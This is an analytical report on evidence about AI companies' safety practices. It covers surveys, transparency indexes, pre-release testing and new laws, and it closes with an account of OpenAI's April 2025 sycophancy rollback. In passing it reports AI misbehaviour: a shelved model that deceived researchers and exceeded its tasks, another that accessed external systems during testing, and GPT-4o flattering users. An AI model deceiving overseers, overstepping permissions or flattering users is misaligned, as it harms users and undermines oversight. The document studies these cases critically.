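Surveys can cover many more companies than interviews, though in less depth. For the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, excluding China. The share who said their organisations had no responsible AI policies fell to 11%, from 24% a year earlier. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations took part in the latest round, in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment.

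The drop from 24% to 11% is large, but the evidence for it is indirect. The survey asked what effects the policies had had, and one possible answer was that the organisation had not introduced any. Nobody checked the answers, and people in charge of AI governance have an obvious reason to say that their organisation has policies. McKinsey also sells advice to companies that want to improve in this area. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that more companies have written policies, not that they follow them.

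The respondents rated their organisations at an average of 2.3 on a four-point scale of "maturity", up from 2.0. At level 2, a company is still working its practices into the organisation, and at level 3, it has all the necessary ones in place. By their own account, most companies have not fully put their policies into practice.

When asked about the main obstacles, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% a lack of resources or budget, and 41% uncertainty about regulation. The first two closely match the findings of the interview studies. But only 14% named a lack of support from executives, which many of the ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues considered the main problem. The most likely explanation is that the two groups have different jobs, since someone who decides how much to invest in AI governance is unlikely to say that executives don't support it.

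The survey also gives reason for caution about the progress on fairness. The share of organisations that said they were actively reducing risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22% in a year, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues, because the survey covers companies in many industries that mostly use AI rather than develop it. The results fit the idea of minimum viable ethics well, since an inaccurate product is bad for business in a way that an unfair one often isn't.

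The published results do not show how many organisations had people check the AI's output or retested their systems after an update. In an earlier survey, McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed everything it produced, such as chatbot answers or advertising images, before anyone used it. About as many said that employees checked a fifth of the output or less. These figures are estimates by people who may not do the checking themselves, and they don't measure how careful the checks were or how many errors they caught. They suggest that a company that says it has "human review" could mean anything from checking all of the output to checking almost none.

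### Do principles change what people do?

Scholars have argued for years about whether published principles make any difference. Two of the best-known critics are Brent Mittelstadt (*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, 2019) and Luke Munn (*The uselessness of AI ethics*, 2022). According to Ali and colleagues, they complain partly that principles are vague and toothless. Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine, which also relies on general principles. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long tradition of professional norms, and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. AI developers have no equivalent of these, so Mittelstadt doubts that principles will guide them in the same way.

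Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) accepts that principles are hard to turn into rules for designers. Seger thinks principles are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of the field, which could affect how developers think about their work even if no decision can be traced to a particular principle.

The interview studies give Seger some support. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said they first realised the subject mattered when their company introduced internal policies on it. In Europe, people more often mentioned privacy law. So a company's statements can change what its employees notice. But when Ahlawat and colleagues asked what persuaded product teams to make changes, the answers were mostly about law, product quality and bad publicity. The critics seem right that principles are weak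 on their own, but "useless" is too strong if principles help create the jobs and reviews that later catch problems.

At least one study has directly tested whether a code of ethics changes people's decisions, though it used a professional code and not a company's AI principles. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each involved an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association for computing professionals, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code had no observable effect on their answers.

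This is good evidence that showing people a code doesn't change how they behave. It is much weaker evidence against Seger, because reading a document once can't reproduce years of working in a culture that takes it seriously. The participants also answered questions about imaginary cases, with no launch date to meet and no reviewer who could stop them. A company could run a more useful experiment by requiring an ethics review for randomly chosen products, then comparing the number of faults users found in those products and in the rest.

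## Published adversarial tests of the leading models

Employees can describe how their company handled a test result, but they rarely give outsiders the result itself. Developers publish some results in the system cards that accompany new models. Most developers publish little detail, though a few publish a lot, and outsiders can verify almost none of it.

### From a list of risks to a release decision

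The largest developers choose which harms to test for in a safety framework, a document that lists severe risks and usually sets a threshold for each, a level of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, summarises what each had published about its leading model by early June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all tested for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, for the ability to speed up AI research, and for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving the people in charge. Anthropic and Google had also tested whether their models could manipulate people, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 did not mention such tests. One of the Index's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous abilities too narrowly and don't explain how they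 choose them.

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product largely measures how well the refusals work. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, developers also test a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. A useful report states which version produced each result, because a low score could mean either that the model couldn't answer or that it refused to. The report should also state whether the company changed the model after testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions that went through their final round of safety tests. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round, though it described the changes.

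Next, the testers try to get the best possible performance out of the model, a process called elicitation. They give it software tools, more computing time to reason, and several attempts at each task. The number of attempts can greatly affect the result. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. OpenAI reported some of GPT-5.5's results on hacking exercises for 12 attempts, and Meta reported results for anything from one attempt to 30. Both choices are reasonable, since a real attacker can keep trying, but readers can't compare the scores without knowing the number of attempts.

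Some of the tests are automated, and in others experts question the model directly. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. They found it good at bringing together published research but weak on anything that needed a new approach, and overconfident about whether a plan would work. Few readers could tell whether a score of 40% on an automated test was alarming without a human score to compare it with. OpenAI gave one set of questions about laboratory problems to 12 people with PhDs and reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

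Safeguards may keep most people from using a model's dangerous ability, so the ability alone does not determine whether a company should release the model. The testers therefore also attack the finished product with its refusals, filters and monitoring switched on. A report on these tests should state how often the attacks succeeded, how much skill they took and whether the fixes held.

Finally, the company compares the results with its thresholds. Meta could not rule out that its model Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it classed the model as high risk. It judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", which met its condition for release, so the soundness of that decision depended on how good Meta's evidence about the safeguards was.

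Many of these decisions also involve considerable judgement. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4.7 although it found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. To decide whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied partly on one senior official's impressions of how employees used the model. This may be sensible when the standard tests have become too easy, but outsiders cannot repeat the assessment.

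Even a careful adversarial test does not show whether a model would help a person do real harm. The best way to find out is a human uplift trial, which randomly gives some people the model and others only ordinary resources, such as the internet, and compares how well they do at a task that stands in for the harmful one. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial of any of the nine companies' leading models. Anthropic had run one on the earlier Opus 4.6, and Panoplia Laboratories had run one in a physical laboratory using several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

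### Thirteen developers and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes/no indicators, on topics ranging from training data to whistleblower protection. Like the study of the White House commitments, it scored what companies disclose, but the researchers worked more closely with the companies. Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators. The researchers prepared the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

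Two researchers separately scored all 1,300 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them, compared with 75.6% in the White House study. The companies could then respond, and most clarified or added to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Because a company could earn a point by publishing something new during the scoring, a high score partly reflects the effort it put into the exercise.

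The average score on the Index was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the Index's history. Google got 41, OpenAI got 35, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 43 in one passage and 46 in another, but only 46 fits the reported average.

Few companies had published much about testing for harm, although almost all had published tests that showed how capable their models were:

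| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 of the 13 (all but Midjourney) |
| Results of risk tests, at release | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Names of the outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | IBM |

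Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the product, whereas published risk results could be used against the companies in court. This is probably right, and it fits what ethics workers said about product teams. In the White House study, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were also among the five companies that had published their release tests. The other two, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in the Transparency Index, so it does not score them.

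IBM's lead on reproducibility is a little less impressive than it looks. Its published risk scores cover areas such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information, and publishing the prompts for such tests does little harm. A developer that tests whether its model helps with biological weapons has a good reason to keep its questions secret, though it could still let trusted outsiders repeat the test. In addition, Wan and colleagues were scoring Granite 3.3, but the risk scores they quote from IBM's report are labelled as results for Granite 3.0.

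A company gets the Index's point for risk tests only if it tests before release and publishes the results at release, so a company that tests thoroughly but reports late does not get it. Google did not get this point for Gemini 2.5, even though it wrote its own report for the Index.

### Why the average fell by 17 points

The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop may partly reflect changes to the index rather than greater secrecy, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could get a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

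The group of companies changed too. The four developers new to the Index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points. The average for the nine companies that appeared in both years fell by only five or six points, based on the changes reported by Wan and colleagues and in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Even that drop includes the effect of the stricter indicators.

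Still, some companies disclosed less. Seven of the nine scored lower than in 2024, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4, though its Llama 2 report described which behaviours it restricted. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it enforced its usage rules, but wrote much less about this for the later o3. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the Index fell from 74% to 30%.

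The 2025 edition came out in December 2025, and Stanford CRFM presents it as the current one. Wan and colleagues refer to a 2026 edition as still to come.

### A panel of experts gives a C+

The Future of Life Institute's Index is more recent and relies more on judgement. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators however they liked, and the institute published only the averages.

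Anthropic got the top overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The report's text also gives OpenAI a C+. The panel failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. For risk assessment, the area that covers testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. On the panel's scale, a C means partial assessments with "little external input".

The evidence behind the risk grades is more useful than the grades. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the institute found no published tests of dangerous abilities for the models it examined. When a company publishes no tests, it is usually unclear whether it ran any. But Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release.

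Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all let outsiders test their models before release, though the amount of access varied. But the institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had asked independent experts to review its own tests. Outside testers may find faults that a company missed, while reviewers examine whether the company's tests were good enough and whether the results support its conclusions. Without such a review, readers have to trust each company's account of the evidence for its own product.

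OpenAI also told the institute that many of its employees had started using GPT-5.5 before outsiders finished testing it. A model can cause harm inside a company too, for example by leaking data or sabotaging research, and tests that end just before public launch come too late to prevent this. Meta reported that its outside tests ended before broad internal use.

### Weaker promises to stop

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to their danger thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what others did, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. According to the panel, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its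 framework.

One argument for such conditions is that if a careful company stops while its rivals carry on, less careful developers may release the same dangerous models. But the conditions also let a company cite a competitor's behaviour to justify a release that its own tests would otherwise have stopped, and outsiders can no longer tell in advance which test result would stop a release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the evidence, because a company that has allowed itself to continue may still decide to stop.

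The institute is not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its panellists share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could test its models very well and still disagree with that statement. Both indicators fall under information sharing, though, so they should not affect the risk assessment grades. The finding about pauses is easier to check than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

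Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies whose model weights anyone can download. It argued that customers decide how to adapt and use its models and can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair point about safeguards, which customers can add or remove, but a weak reason for publishing no tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. IBM also releases its weights, yet it led the Transparency Index on publishing risk tests. Axios printed no reply from the other companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that more companies now answer its survey than at first, which he took as a sign that they care.

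### Late reports and a cancelled release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. People were therefore using the model before they could read the test results, though the delay does not show that Google skipped its tests. A late report can still help customers decide how to use a product, but it comes too late for outsiders to object before the release. Late publication also makes it harder to tell whether the company had finished testing when it decided to release the product.

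The best recent evidence that test results can affect whether a company releases a model comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters (September 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

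OpenAI ran the tests, disliked the results and gave up a launch that was only weeks away, at a time when it was releasing new models every few weeks. This is much stronger evidence than another system card. The decision came almost four months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, so the panel could not consider it when grading OpenAI.

It is less clear what the decision implies about other risks. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be especially good at working without human help, and an agent that ignores instructions and exceeds its permissions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The interview studies found that companies were most willing to fix ethical problems when doing so also improved the product, and this case fits that pattern. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that gave too much help to someone planning an attack. OpenAI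 also both set the standard and judged that the model had not met it.

OpenAI had already changed its plans once that summer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and tightened the controls on its research systems. The test itself went wrong, since a test of dangerous abilities is supposed to keep the model away from real targets, but OpenAI responded by delaying work it wanted to do.

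In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. It also described a new rule that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If OpenAI follows this rule, it will fix much of the problem with internal use that the institute criticised in July. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed the company by only weeks.

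### What California and the EU now require

Some of this reporting is no longer voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Act requires large developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise how the developer assessed catastrophic risks under its own safety framework, what it found, and how far it involved outside evaluators. Laws in New York and Illinois contain similar provisions.

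Under these rules, a report published three weeks after the release of a covered model would miss a legal deadline, as well as being late in principle. But the developer writes its own framework for assessing the risks. The provision on outside evaluators only requires disclosure, so a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The law concerns catastrophic risks, so a company could comply without publishing anything about whether its chatbot discriminates or gives bad medical advice.

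Signatories to the EU code of practice also promise to use testing methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", to include open-ended testing as well as fixed sets of questions, and to try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. The tests must be reproducible, and their results must also apply outside the test itself. The code also exempts signatories from using independent evaluators if they cannot find suitable ones after a reasonable effort. According to Wan and colleagues, companies can face penalties from 2 August 2026 for breaking the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

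The code is much weaker on public disclosure, only encouraging signatories to consider publishing what they document. A company can therefore run every required test, show the results to regulators and publish nothing, which makes compliance hard to judge from outside. Mistral, for instance, signed the whole code, but the Future of Life Institute found no published risk tests for its model Mistral Large 3. Mistral would be in breach only if the model is capable enough for the testing duties to apply and the company has not run the tests privately.

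There are some signs that the laws are changing what companies write down. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI says it will keep using its older framework alongside the new one, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The new document is only the company's own description of its compliance.

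Google provides the clearest example of the EU code's possible effect on testing. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of the risks that signatories must consider. Wan and colleagues noticed that Google had added this risk to its safety framework, and Google later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for it, partly by studying whether conversations with the model changed people's beliefs. Google might have done this anyway, since researchers had been studying the problem for years, but the timing suggests that the code had some influence. The code can't be the reason its signatories scored 11 points higher than other companies on the Transparency Index, because it appeared while the researchers were already collecting and scoring the reports.

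Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside checks. Its law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to examine whether they have met their duties under the law, including those concerning their own safety frameworks. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the law, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

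## Testing each update: the GPT-4o release of April 2025

Most published safety tests concern new models, but developers also change the models people already use. In the year after OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

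OpenAI then explained in public why its checks had not stopped the release, which companies rarely do. It published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, at the end of April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Nobody outside the company has audited either account. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), offers a partial check. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. The posts and the investigation concern only one update at one company.

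### How user ratings came to reward flattery

To update a model, OpenAI trains it further in two stages. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts.

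For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like being agreed with. OpenAI made other changes too, including to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

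A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone intending to reward flattery. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and it wins at any weight above 37.5%. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

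The risk extends beyond thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers often train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines this method and defines sycophancy more narrowly than OpenAI does, as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. If the people choosing prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn the same preference.

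### Good scores and a bad feeling

OpenAI put the update through several checks before release and watched how people used it afterwards:

| Safeguard | What it covered | Result | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Counted in favour |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure | Did not block it |
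| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions from talking to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off | None |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it | Decided the matter |
| Monitoring after release | Early use, internal signals and user feedback | Fault clear by Sunday | Led to the withdrawal |

OpenAI had promised the White House little of this testing. But the principles it had published in its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, the fault in this update. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve updates measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not become part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

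A week after the release, OpenAI described the checks in detail and said it had carried them all out. It reserved red-teaming for the most advanced models and risky new products, so a routine update could be released without it.

The hands-on testers came closest to stopping the release. In what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to a new version and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. OpenAI says some of them worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Employees gave the New York Times a somewhat different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found this version off. The newspaper described it as too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

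Both accounts could be true if the formal test results did not include the Slack discussion. The difference matters because overriding vague unease is easier to excuse than overriding a warning about a fault named in the company's own rules. OpenAI admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

The decision-makers weighed good test scores and favorable A/B test results against what OpenAI calls "subjective flags". They launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks, and OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

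Commercial aims probably made the A/B results more persuasive. By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Four employees told the New York Times that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily.

But the A/B test was also a poor check on this fault, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If the training had taught the model to flatter people into pressing thumbs-up, that would have looked like a success in the A/B test. The favourable results from training and testing were therefore not independent evidence.

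### From release to withdrawal

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The company has since admitted that the notes did not contain enough information.

Users noticed the change at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that people on Reddit compared answers in which ChatGPT seemed to cheer on users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on X that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters people too much.

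OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, because this was faster than replacing the model. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman announced on Tuesday 29 April that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

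This was a quick response by most standards, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad answers could affect many of them.

The rollback was also only a partial fix. It restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI also changed the restored version's system prompt, though it later noted that such changes affect a model's output less than further training does.

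By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT. In one, the parents of a California teenager allege that the chatbot contributed to their son's suicide in April. His conversations about suicide had begun in March, so the April update cannot be the whole explanation even if the allegations are true. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but this count doesn't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

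### Why ratings hid what complaints revealed

User ratings work as a reporting system for many faults, because a user who gets broken code or a wrong train time will be annoyed and may press thumbs-down. They work less well for sycophancy, because the person it harms may enjoy it. Someone whose bad plan has just been lavishly praised has little reason to complain, and a thumbs-up from that person goes into the data as evidence of a good answer.

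Research on other models supports this explanation. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* summarises a study in which 11 AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In an experiment, people who read a sycophantic model's answers or talked to it became more convinced that they were in the right, which makes them poor judges of the answers' quality.

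The complaints that led to the rollback came largely from people who noticed the flattery and disliked it. They could also compare answers in public and see a pattern that no single conversation would show. OpenAI had received an earlier warning of a sort in March, when people emailed Altman and other leaders about incredible conversations with ChatGPT, which they said understood them as no person ever had. These emails were hardly complaints, but Altman asked staff to look into them. At the time, the company's investigators were searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of psychological distress. Formal channels for reporting harm could also miss such cases if they relied on delighted users to recognise that something was wrong.

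OpenAI has since found a safer use for some user feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test that used prompts from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, to see whether the new model made fewer of them. The users' flags help to choose the questions, but a model with web access grades the answers. This works for factual errors, which someone can check, but it still depends on users to notice them first.

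### Did OpenAI keep its new promises?

In the May post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce small updates, explain their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a version before release.

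OpenAI had a sycophancy test in use by August 2025. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Both improvements are large, and the A/B results are more convincing because they come from a random sample of real answers. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so the model could be expected to do well on a similar test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that training against obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice.

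Many users complained that GPT-5 felt colder than GPT-4o, to which they had become attached. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman responded by bringing GPT-4o back for paying users. GPT-4o had scored almost three times worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's own sycophancy test, and OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. There is a case for letting adults choose, but OpenAI was clearly still under pressure to please users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

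There is good evidence that OpenAI now compares versions of the same model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the 3 October version and includes a new test of emotional reliance. OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, gives separate scores for the original GPT-5.5 Instant and its May and June updates. The table of scores does not show whether OpenAI ran those tests before it released each update. The card's list of contents includes tests on mental health and emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may measure sycophancy without publishing the result.

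Monitoring after release has also caught at least one fault. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after its release, because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content. Another side effect took longer to come to light. An update on 10 January 2026 accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking on one setting, and OpenAI did not reverse the change until 4 February.

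The promise to block launches is harder to assess. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI acknowledged that the previous model, GPT-5.1, had scored lower on tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Those scores did not prevent GPT-5.1's release. A similar conflict arose in August 2026 over GPT-5.6 Sol. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its answers complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in bad answers in tests with real users.

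This looks uncomfortably like April 2025, with one worrying result and a reassuring live test. The decision was better in some ways. The live test measured harmful answers as well as user satisfaction, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI published the conflicting results and said it would investigate. But the company had promised to block launches over this sort of evidence even when A/B tests looked good, and it did not say how large a drop would be enough to block one.

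OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits the promise better, because the model's reported faults included deception, which OpenAI had listed as a blocking concern sixteen months earlier. By then OpenAI had also begun requiring models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It adopted these tests after a security incident, so the flattery episode was probably not the main reason for them.

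OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. It now announces even small changes of tone, such as an update in March 2026 that reduced "teaser-style phrasing". A voice update in June 2025 came with a list of known limitations, but the notes for the February, March and May 2026 updates to its Instant models list none. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that when the May update came out, Michelle Pokras, an OpenAI research lead, wrote on X that it improved on sycophancy. The official note mentioned only style and quality, so users who relied on it would not have known that sycophancy had changed.

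## User reports and flagged accounts at chatbot companies

Users exposed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 by complaining about it in public. Other complaints go through a company's own channels, and the channel affects who sees a complaint and what they can do about it.

Chatbot companies receive four main kinds of report. An answer rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An abuse report alleges that some content is illegal or breaks the company's rules. A security report describes a technical weakness, such as a way to read other people's conversations. A flaw report describes a fault in the model that isn't a security weakness, such as bias against job applicants with foreign names or a tendency to give dangerous medical advice. Companies also flag accounts themselves, often with automated filters. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a ChatGPT user who, eight months later,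 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### Where reports get lost

A rating takes one click and doesn't record the user's reason. Someone who dislikes a joke and someone who has received instructions for self-harm can both press thumbs-down. Companies can use ratings in bulk to train a model or compare two versions, but averaging them can easily hide a rare and serious fault.

Abuse reports should get individual attention. ChatGPT users can flag content in the product or fill in a web form. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that it checks reported content against its own rules and, if the content passes, against any law the user says it breaks. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one the user chose, and close the report without action if they find none.

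This process suits content that people share with each other. The penalties OpenAI listed for 2024 include closing an account, disabling a link to a shared conversation, blocking a search result and removing a custom chatbot from its store. But if ChatGPT gives a teenager dangerous advice in a private conversation, there may be no offender to ban, and deleting one answer won't stop the model from giving the same advice to someone else. The reviewer would have to pass the report to the people who train the model. OpenAI's 2024 description of the process doesn't mention that step, so a reviewer could agree that the answer was harmful but have no way to fix the cause.

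The process is clearest for security reports, because software companies have handled them for decades. The finder describes the weakness, an engineer reproduces it and writes a fix, and the finder can then publish the details. A report can go no further than the first step if the company decides that the problem is outside the scope of its programme.

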